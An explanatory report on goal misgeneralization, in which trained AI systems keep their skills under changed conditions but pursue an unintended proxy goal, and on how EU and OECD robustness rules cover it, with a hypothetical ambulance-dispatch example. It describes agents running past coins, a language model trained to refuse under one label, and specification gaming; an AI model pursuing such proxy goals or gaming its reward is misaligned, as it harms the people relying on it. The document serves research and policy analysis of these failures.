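# Goal misgeneralization treated as robustness to distribution shift in AI policy

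## What is goal misgeneralization, and how does it differ from other failures under changed conditions?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained AI system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when designers reward exactly the right behaviour throughout training, because the system may learn a different goal that fits the training situations equally well. Researchers began using the term in 2022.

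AI policy seldom mentions goal misgeneralization. Laws and official frameworks contain robustness requirements, which roughly concern a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change, and they cover goal misgeneralization, if at all, as one more loss of performance. Examples include Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and the "valid and reliable" characteristic in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whether goal misgeneralization belongs under robustness depends on how much it has in common with other failures under changed conditions.

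### Training, reward and changed conditions

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and run a procedure that adjusts those values until the outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that produced most of the early evidence on goal misgeneralization, the system (the "agent") takes actions in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, which the training procedure uses to measure success. Training strengthens whatever patterns of action led to more reward. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a "policy", a term unrelated to public policy.

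Reward shapes behaviour only in the situations that training contains. Those situations, and how often each occurs, make up the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained on and the conditions it meets in use. Inputs unlike anything in training are out-of-distribution. Some shift is close to unavoidable outside a laboratory. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) mentions interference from people and other machines, materials that a robot's gripper cannot handle, and mechanical wear.

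Machine-learning systems commonly perform worse after a distribution shift, and researchers have studied this for a long time. Until recently, they mostly pictured a system that stops doing anything sensible.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that most later writing on the subject retells. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game from the Procgen collection of arcade-style games. A program generates the levels in these games, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a handful of them.

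The agent starts at the left of a level, sees the screen as raw pixels, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The intended goal is to get the coin, and the reward matches it exactly. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 generated levels, the agent reliably reached the coin.

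Langosco and colleagues then changed only the coin's position, moving it to a random spot that the agent could still reach, in levels of a kind it had never seen. The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally went straight past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same.

What had happened is easy to see afterwards. In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" called for the same actions in every single level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The coin's position was a fixed feature, an aspect of the world that never varied. "Go right" was a proxy, an aim that coincided with the intended goal for as long as that feature held still. A level with the coin somewhere else is a disambiguating case, one where the two goals call for different actions, and training had contained none.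 (Agents that met even a small share of such levels in training did far better.)

"Go right" is also the learned goal, in the sense of the goal that best describes what the trained agent does. This doesn't imply that the network has desires, and a follow-up test shows why that caution is sensible. The training method used in CoinRun has two parts, an "actor" that picks the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. This meant the learned goal might be "reach the wall", so Langosco and colleagues tested that by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. The actor's moves fitted "go right" and the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall", which are two different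 proxies for reaching the coin.

The agent did not ignore the coin completely. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some by accident, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. Their ordinary agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline would predict, so "ignores the coin" is a fair but approximate summary of the behaviour.

The same game also shows the older kind of failure, capability misgeneralization, in which a system becomes incompetent out of distribution. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare the version with the moved coin to one in which they corrupted the agent's view by changing the contrast of the image, leaving the level and the coin the same. The agent could no longer use what it saw and lost its skill. An agent in this state dies or gets stuck, without heading anywhere in particular.

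Reward falls in both cases, so comparing the average score before and after the change is not enough to tell them apart.

### Two definitions

If the score cannot separate the two failures, a definition needs another criterion. Langosco and colleagues use goal-directedness. Under their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is better explained as pursuing some reward function than as the output of an unoptimised policy.

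To make "better explained" exact they compared two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did in an episode. The first is the agent mixture, p_agt(τ). Take a list of goals that something might be pursuing in this environment and give each a prior weight. For each goal, work out how likely this particular path would be if the policy were pursuing it, and add up the weighted results. The second is the device mixture, p_dev(τ). Here the list contains "devices", fixed rules that turn an observation into an action without regard to any outcome, and the same weighted sum gives the probability that a rule of that sort produced the path. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when, on average over the policy's trajectories,

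p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The first list may include the intended goal, but the inequality can hold without it. Some goal has to account for the path, and one can then ask which goal accounts for it best.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with paths they scripted themselves. The first two columns of the table are negative logarithms, so a lower figure means a more probable path.

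| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the wandering path as a device and the other three as agents. The path to the old location is as goal-directed as the path of the policy that gets everything right, and only the reward distinguishes them, so the definition needs both the agent test and the reward. The definition is also hard to use outside a grid. Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible prior over goals is generally difficult to write down and that the calculations quickly become intractable in a large environment, so nobody is going to compute p_agt for a commercial product.

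The other definition comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It is meant to cover any learning system, including language models. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in the new setting has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well, whether or not the network represents the task internally. Provisionally, a system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning would bring out good performance much faster than training from scratch.

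The first of the three conditions, which the definition from Langosco and colleagues lacks, limits the term to cases where the system could have done the right thing but did something else. A CoinRun level might put the coin on a ledge that takes a double jump, which the agent never learned. The agent would run underneath and carry on to the end of the level. This would meet the Langosco definition, because the agent's reward is low and its path is plainly goal-directed. But the agent could not have got that coin whatever its goal was, so Shah and colleagues would class this as a capability failure.

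It also makes the diagnosis more demanding. A low score and purposeful-looking behaviour are not enough, because someone has to show that the agent had the ability. Even CoinRun is not clear-cut, since Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained on a fixed coin might not recognise the coin elsewhere, which one could call a failure of perception. The tuning test at least allows this to be checked by experiment. If the agent collects coins anywhere after a little extra training, the capability was already present.

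A more recent experiment was designed to separate goal misgeneralization from a loss of capability. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put one of two labels, A or B, in front of multiple-choice questions. They first trained a small language model on sample answers from two invented characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The resulting model answered as each character about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's accuracy before either stage of training. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model can hardly have lost the ability to answer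 them. Training had reinforced Alice's behavior as a whole, including her refusals under label B.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted the refusals deliberately. They present the result as an existence proof and do not suggest that ordinary training produces such clear-cut cases. It is debatable whether steady refusal counts as pursuing another goal, but it is clearly not incompetence. Judged by the score alone, however, the fall from 0.40 to zero would look exactly like incompetence.

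### When it can happen

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot arise.

1. Training must be diverse enough to build robust capabilities. An agent that has seen too little variety tends to memorise sequences of moves, and when conditions change it simply falls over.
2. There must be a proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it afterwards. The policy did earn high reward in training, so whatever it was doing there must have tracked the intended goal.

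Varied training is the usual remedy for brittleness, but under condition 1 it also helps make goal misgeneralization possible, because it gives the agent the competence to pursue the wrong goal. Varying the CoinRun levels did not correct the agent's goal as long as the coin stayed in the same place.

Later work has made condition 2 precise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a short proof for the case where two goals, U and Ũ, have exactly the same best policies in every training condition, but in some other condition every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. An agent that is good at pursuing Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U in training, because the best policies coincide there. In the other condition, it remains competent but does badly by U. A training procedure that guarantees only a capable agent with top scores in training may therefore produce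 this agent, and its scores would not reveal the problem.

The proxy and the intended goal do not have to coincide perfectly in training either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", in which cases that distinguish the proxy from the goal make up a share α of the training situations and a larger share β of the situations in use. The worrying combination is α near zero and β near one. Real training always tolerates some shortfall from perfect reward, and they prove that if the tolerated shortfall is at least α (with rewards scaled from 0 to 1), some policy that pursues the proxy throughout still counts as good enough in training.

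The two conditions are necessary and fairly easy to meet, since almost any practical task calls for varied training and proxies are common in complicated environments. They are not sufficient, because an agent trained under both may still learn the intended goal. Which goal the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method, meaning their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

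It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow in a given case. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects that it had not had to choose between before. Shape generally guided the choice more than colour did. In one of the Langosco mazes, an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line, and then had to pick between a yellow gem and a red line, went by colour 89 percent of the time. The difficulty is that the set-ups differ in many details, and the training reward, though correct in both, did not determine which feature the agent would follow.

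### The difference from specification gaming

In specification gaming, a better-known failure, the designers' reward or instruction is flawed and the AI system exploits the flaw. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the specification is correct. The score is a practical sign of the difference, because a system that games its specification scores well on the stated reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly.

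Designers can specify a goal imperfectly, and the system can then also generalise badly from the imperfect version, as Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. When the feedback came from human raters, it may also be unclear what the specification was. For such cases, the DeepMind group propose in a follow-up post, *More Examples of Goal Misgeneralization*, asking how the raters would have scored the behaviour the designers wanted, had the system produced it. If the raters would have preferred it to what the system did, the feedback was right and the system misgeneralised. If not, the system was gaming a bad specification. The group expect this question to get harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

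### A robustness failure, by its discoverers' own account

Regulators who treat goal misgeneralization as a robustness problem are using a classification that already existed in technical research. Shah and colleagues introduce it as "a specific form of robustness failure for learning algorithms". Langosco and colleagues call it a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure. An earlier version of their paper used the name "objective robustness failure", which they dropped partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) places goal misgeneralization under "the distribution shift challenge", and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes it as a well-researched robustness failure. It also fits broad definitions of robustness. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research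 priorities in AI safety, describes robust systems as ones that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances", including when they receive unfamiliar inputs. An agent that runs past the coin is not robust by this definition.

The researchers who classed goal misgeneralization as a failure of robustness to distribution shift also insisted on giving it a separate name. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018, before the name existed, separated "benign" generalization failures, where an agent stops being capable, from "malign" ones, where it capably pursues something unintended. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate manipulation, which also has its own causes and problems within the larger field.

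Langosco and colleagues give goal misgeneralization a separate name mainly because of the harm that competence can do. An incompetent system causes accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would never reach by chance, and they see no limit in principle to how bad those states might be. CoinRun does not demonstrate this, because the lowest possible score is zero and an agent that runs past the coin does no worse than one stuck against a wall. It even does slightly better, since it sometimes hits the coin by accident.

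The evidence comes from another of the DeepMind group's examples, in which an agent had learned to follow an expert around a set of coloured spheres. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores around zero in that game, so the coherent failure was clearly worse than the incoherent one. But this is one toy environment, where an agent can keep collecting penalties by following a wrong route, and how often real tasks work that way is an open question.

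There is better evidence that the agents' behaviour is coherent. Brown and Young first asked whether their agents would behave erratically when choosing between unfamiliar pairs of objects, since training had not taught them how to choose. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted the scores to the agent's choices on some of the pairs, and used them to predict its choices on the rest. The predictions identified the more frequently chosen object 89.73 percent of the time, so the agents had something close to a stable ranking of the objects. The networks and mazes were small, but the result is evidence against the idea that out-of-distribution behaviour is mostly noise.

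Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from incompetence also matters because the same repair can affect them differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans using two learned components, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores those consequences. If engineers improve the predictions, an incompetent system copes better with new conditions, but a system with a systematic bias in its scoring plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. Measures that usually help a system generalise may therefore be useless or harmful when the scoring is at fault, and a drop in performance does not show which component is at fault.

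## What do AI policy texts mean by robustness?

Researchers and policymakers use "robustness" for a system's ability to keep performing well either when someone tampers with its inputs or when its environment changes without anyone intending harm. For a time, some researchers also used it for keeping the right goal. A system can have two of these three properties and lack the other.

### Three properties under one word

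A system is adversarially robust if it still performs well when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs, its training data or the model itself. In 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines, gave a standard example: an attacker can make an image classifier confuse a school bus with an ostrich by slightly changing the picture's pixel values.

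Natural robustness, also called non-adversarial robustness, means maintaining performance under unintended changes such as noise or distribution shift. The agent from the CoinRun experiment lacked this robustness, because a change in image contrast left it unable to play.

Objective robustness means continuing to pursue the intended goal under distribution shift. In one experiment, an agent meant to collect a coin lacked this robustness. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past it.

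| | Adversarial robustness | Natural robustness | Objective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Inputs, training data or the model | Inputs or surroundings | A fixed feature begins to vary, so that a proxy and the intended goal come apart |
| Who or what causes it | An attacker | Usually nobody in particular | Usually nobody in particular |
| What testers measure | Performance under attack | Performance before and after the change | Which goal the behaviour fits in disambiguating cases |
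| Usual remedy | Training on attack examples, attack detection, security controls | Broader data, stress tests, monitoring, fallback plans | Training that includes disambiguating cases |

The categories of robustness can overlap, because adversarial and natural robustness differ in who causes the change, while natural and objective robustness differ in what breaks. Suppose a rival deliberately moves the coin, knowing that the CoinRun agent always runs to the right. This is an attack, but the agent has the same flaw and does exactly what it did when a program placed the coin at random.

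Langosco and colleagues note that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. They point to a dispute over whether adversarial examples are "bugs or features". If an attack exploits a pattern that did predict the right label, the classifier is in a sense competent but relying on the wrong cue. The distinction is easier to draw for an agent that acts in an environment, because its capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works and its goal to understanding the reward.

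### Distributional shift in safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early account of the problem, sets out five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour. It sorts them by where the design process goes wrong. Designers may write down the wrong objective, they may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or they may have the right objective and still get bad behaviour because the training data are poor or the model is too limited. "Robustness to distributional shift" belongs to the last group.

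Goal misgeneralization fits only part of Amodei and colleagues' description of this group. The objective is correct and the training data leave something out, but they also describe the group as cases in which the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. Most of their examples fit that description. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but remains confident. An agent running a power grid wrongly perceives a shortage in one region and overloads the grid. Better information would fix both, but it would not help an agent that knows where the coin is and has learned to run to the right.

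"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash the office pets with soap. The robot may have mistaken an animal for a dirty object, or it may have learned to wash anything dirty, animals included. The paper doesn't separate these explanations. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, distinguished benign from malign failures two years later.

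Amodei and colleagues also state the problem formally. A model trains on a distribution p₀ but encounters a different distribution p* in use. They want it to perform well on p* most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The CoinRun agent did neither. Its estimates of future reward did not discernibly depend on the coin, so they would not have warned anyone that it was performing badly.

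The mathematics shows where a standard remedy stops working. One common assumption, covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs x changes but the right output y for each input does not:

p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x).

If the correct output for a given input stays the same after the shift, engineers can weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. CoinRun fits this assumption well enough, since the best move on a given screen does not change. If cases that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one make up a share α of training and a share β of use, with everything else unchanged, each such case gets the weight β/α. When α is 1 percent and β is 90 percent, the weight is 90, and a few examples dominate the result. Amodei and colleagues warn of this instability when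 the two distributions are far apart. In CoinRun α was zero, so training contained no such cases to weight.

The other suggestions are training on several distributions, stress-testing on sufficiently different ones, detecting unfamiliar situations and asking people for help. Training on several distributions could correct a wrong goal if the wrong goal and the intended one happened to lead to different behavior in one of them. The general advice doesn't include looking for such a distribution.

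The early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness" for whether the learned goal, which they call the behavioural objective R′, still matches the rewarded objective R after a distribution shift. Measuring general competence does not show whether the two still match. Langosco and colleagues dropped the word "robustness" when they adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

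Researchers continue to study safety through distribution shift. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. It argues that methods for one can sometimes achieve an aim of the other, and that the two fields can adapt each other's methods where their definitions agree. This is a good reason to study the two subjects together, but the definitions need checking first, because a method that preserves a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily keep it pursuing the intended goal.

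### The EU guidelines and the White Paper

European policy initially treated robustness and safety as separate requirements. They were two of the ten requirements for trustworthy AI in the December 2018 draft of the AI HLEG guidelines. Under "Robustness", the group wanted algorithms to cope with errors and inconsistencies, and it discussed reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack and a fallback plan. Under "Safety", it wanted assurance that a system would do "what it is supposed to do" without harming users, resources or the environment.

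The robustness heading covered both attacks and ordinary errors from the start. The group mentioned corruption through "exposure to unexpected situations" in its paragraph on attacks. The part closest to objective robustness, that the system does what it is supposed to do, was under safety.

The group also touched on goals elsewhere in the draft. In the requirement on human oversight, the group wrote that systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This is very close to goal misgeneralization, which concerns behaviour in situations that the training feedback did not cover. In the paragraph on attacks, the group described a hacked system that would "purposefully follow a different course of action than its original purpose", though in this case an intruder causes the change.

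The draft's most explicit discussion of goals was in a footnote on possible long-term concerns. The group wrote that a future general AI that repeatedly improved itself might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in, but said that this did not yet apply to current systems. Its members disagreed about the whole subsection and said so in the text. The subsection was also based on the premise that engineers precisely specify the targets of current AI. The later CoinRun result is consistent with that premise but shows that a precise target is not enough.

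The final version of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, from April 2019, has seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. One of them is "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's summary of this requirement covers resilience, security, safety with a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Under the same heading, the full guidelines also include the more general aim that systems should "reliably behave as intended".

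The Commission kept this combination in its White Paper on AI of February 2020, a consultation document that preceded the AI Act. It again wanted systems to behave reliably as intended, this time under "Robustness and accuracy". It then proposed four elements for future rules:

- robustness and accuracy, or at least a correct indication of accuracy, throughout the life cycle
- reproducible outcomes
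- adequate handling of errors and inconsistencies
- resilience against open attacks and subtler manipulation of data or algorithms

None of these elements concerns which goal a system has learned. A footnote to the White Paper's record-keeping proposals does mention documenting what the model "shall optimise for". An inspector could use such a record to see what the developers asked for in training. For the CoinRun agent, the record would correctly list "get the coin", whatever goal the agent had learned.

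### The AI Act separates attacks from errors

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, with binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, including certain systems that help judges research and apply the law. The draft also began to separate the two meanings of robustness. A recital on cybersecurity, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, covered data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data) and adversarial attacks. The separation was incomplete, because the recital on technical robustness still mentioned malicious actions alongside errors, faults and unexpected situations.

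The legislators went further in the final EU AI Act, removing the reference to malicious actions from *Recital 75*, on technical robustness. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Adversarial examples come under paragraph 5, as a matter of cybersecurity.

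In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) map the technical terms "natural robustness" to Article 15(4) and "adversarial robustness" to Article 15(5). This helps engineers see which research bears on each duty, even though the Act calls only one of them "robustness".

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act still combines two meanings of robustness under "technical robustness and safety", which covers both robustness "in the case of problems" and resilience against attempts to alter a system for unlawful use. This is probably because the recital summarises the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which combined them in the same way. The practical effect is likely to be small, since the recital describes the guidelines' principles as non-binding and Article 15 contains the duties.

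This two-part scheme has no category for objective robustness, because it sorts failures by whether an outsider caused them, and a wrong goal can lead to failure either way. If a rival moves the coin to exploit the agent's habit, Article 15(5) seems to apply. If the coin moves by chance, the case falls under Article 15(4) by default, provided that its wording is broad enough. Neither classification shows that the agent kept its skill and used it for something else. A third paragraph for "goal failures" would not fit neatly either, because it would overlap with the existing two.

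### Does "as intended" include the goal?

The criticism that policymakers conflate different kinds of robustness is therefore partly right. The early European texts combined attacks with accidental errors, and the AI Act has largely separated them. For natural and objective robustness, the problem is more omission than conflation. The expert group could hardly have used a term that researchers had not yet introduced, and Langosco and colleagues published what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization only after the guidelines appeared.

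On a plain reading, the 2019 guidelines also cover goal misgeneralization, because an agent that runs past the coin does not "reliably behave as intended", whatever the reason. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 statement of research priorities describes robust systems in almost the same words, so the broad sense is still in use.

If an assessor turns the general aim into separate checks, one for each component in the Commission's summary, the CoinRun agent could pass them all and still fail the general aim. Its behaviour is reproducible, since agents from different random starting points all learned to run right. It is accurate on levels like those in training, and nobody has attacked it. It may have a fallback plan, but something has to trigger the plan, and the agent keeps moving smoothly through the level. The assessor would catch the problem only by testing the agent with the coin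 somewhere else.

Later European texts both narrowed and reopened the idea that systems should behave as intended. The EU AI Act's summary of the guidelines omits this aim. The 2021 draft used a similar phrase in its recital on data quality, which described good data as helping to ensure that a high-risk system "performs as intended and safely". This made intended behaviour a reason to demand good data, which is narrower than requiring the behaviour itself.

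Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, on robustness, leaves more room for goal misgeneralization than the 2021 draft did, although nothing suggests that the legislators had it in mind. In the draft, "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" described the possible results of malicious actions. The final version connects the phrase to limitations within a system or its environment, and its examples include "unexpected situations". A coin in a new place is an unexpected situation, and one can reasonably call a wrongly learned goal a limitation within the system. The recital's example of a technical solution is a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when it detects certain anomalies or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. This would help only if the wrong goal caused a detectable anomaly or led the system outside those boundaries.

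The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, left the meaning of robustness more open. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI includes "robustness, security and safety" among five values-based principles. Under *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. In its explanatory notes, the OECD describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. This description also groups attacks with accidents, which matters less in a set of general principles than in a law with separate duties. Goal misgeneralization fits the idea of adverse conditions rather badly, though, because a coin in the middle of a level is no harder to reach than one at the end.

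The OECD's 2024 revision added a more useful provision, that people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits "undesired behaviour". The OECD's announcement presented the change as a response to safety concerns, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, included it in a comparison of the old and new texts. The provision applies whether the behaviour comes from an attack, incompetence or a wrong goal, so people don't have to know the cause before stopping the system. They still have to notice that the behaviour is undesired, and they need to know the cause to repair the system.

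Technical standards have to be more exact than principles. Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue that the AI Act's requirements are too vague to tell engineers easily how to comply, and that standards can supply the missing detail. The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". NIST uses a closely related definition. "Any circumstances" covers attacks, noise and changes like the moved coin in CoinRun, so whether the definition covers a system that pursues the wrong goal depends on what the tester counts as performance.

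Moving the coin in a CoinRun level has little effect on whether the agent reaches the end alive, so the agent looks robust by that measure. Measured by coins collected, its performance falls sharply, just as it would if the agent had lost its skill. A tester who records both measures can tell the two failures apart, because only the agent with the wrong goal still reaches the end. Langosco and colleagues did this, but they could do so only because they already suspected that the agent was heading for the end of the level.

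## Does Article 15 of the EU AI Act cover a system that competently pursues the wrong goal?

Article 15 most likely covers such a system, because most of the duties it imposes concern results, and the system's results get worse when conditions change. But an assessor applying the Article would record a loss of accuracy and would not have to ask what caused it. The Act also defines performance as an "ability", which weakens the case for coverage, because a system that pursues the wrong goal may have every ability its job requires.

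### Who has to comply, and from when

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, and the provider must comply with it. The provider is roughly the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices or toys. Others are high-risk because they are used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement.

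No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. Article 15's duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 15 or the definition of performance. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

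Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Goal misgeneralization typically appears when the world changes without any change to the design, so an older system could visibly start pursuing the wrong goal and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

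### The missing standard

Article 15 contains no thresholds or test methods. In EU product law, these usually come from harmonised standards, and a provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the European Union timeline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

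The robustness standard is less far along than those for most of the other topics. In December 2025, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, still expected accuracy and robustness to share one standard, Part 2 of a series called "AI trustworthiness framework". In Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, Part 2 is about transparency, and none of the three parts listed covers accuracy or robustness. Accuracy is now Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness is Part 5, and the project entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. DIN also lists a draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but with an abstract about transparency. The draft cybersecurity standard, by contrast, went out for comment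 in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

Until Part 5 exists, providers have only general guidance. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found that the EU had adopted just one international standard on robustness, a technical report on neural networks that they call "highly generic". They argue that a robustness claim means little unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. "Robust to dissimilar inputs", for example, is too vague to test. A provider who picks the wrong aspect or the wrong changes can assess a system carefully and still miss that it pursues the wrong goal.

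### Two emergency-dispatch systems

Suppose two companies sell AI systems that decide which emergency call an ambulance crew should serve first. Annex III includes systems that set priorities in emergency dispatch, so both are high-risk. Whenever a crew becomes free, calls are waiting from both the city centre and the suburbs. A decision is correct if the system sends the crew to the most urgent call. Both systems decide correctly in 95 percent of cases. Then a river floods the suburbs, and the accuracy of both falls to 60 percent.

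System A sometimes misjudges urgency when callers on bad lines describe emergencies unlike those in its training data, and its error rate is about the same wherever the callers are.

System B still judges urgency well, finds routes around closed roads and gets crews to their destinations quickly. But in its training data, the most urgent call nearly always came from the city centre, and it learned to serve the most urgent *central* call first. When only suburban calls are waiting, it ranks them correctly, so it has the skills the job needs.

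| Correct decisions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood, all cases | 95% | 95% |
| Most urgent call in the centre (95% of cases) | 95% | 100% |
| Most urgent call in the suburbs (5% of cases) | 95% | 0% |
| During the flood, all cases | 60% | 60% |
| Most urgent call in the centre (60% of cases) | 60% | 100% |
| Most urgent call in the suburbs (40% of cases) | 60% | 0% |

Engineers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on changed data, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain. The smaller the difference, the more robust the model. Here the calculation is the same for both systems:

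95 − 60 = 35 percentage points.

By this measure the two systems are equally fragile, but the flood affected them differently. System A became less accurate in both areas. System B's accuracy did not change in either area. It was always right about the centre and always wrong about the suburbs, and its overall score fell only because more of the urgent calls now came from the suburbs.

The difference between the systems would affect how long callers wait. Suppose a suburban call remains the most urgent one on the list. If System A's errors are independent, each free crew has a 60 percent chance of going to that call. The caller waits for an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, crews, and the chance of still waiting after five crews is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. With System B, the caller waits until no central calls are left, which could take hours on a busy night.

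### Consistent performance and declared accuracy

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistency, though how low would depend on the context.

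This test can't separate the two systems either. If the flood lasts one month in ten, both have an average monthly accuracy of 91.5 percent and a standard deviation of 10.5 points. A regulator might well decide this is too much variation for an ambulance service, and both providers would then be in breach.

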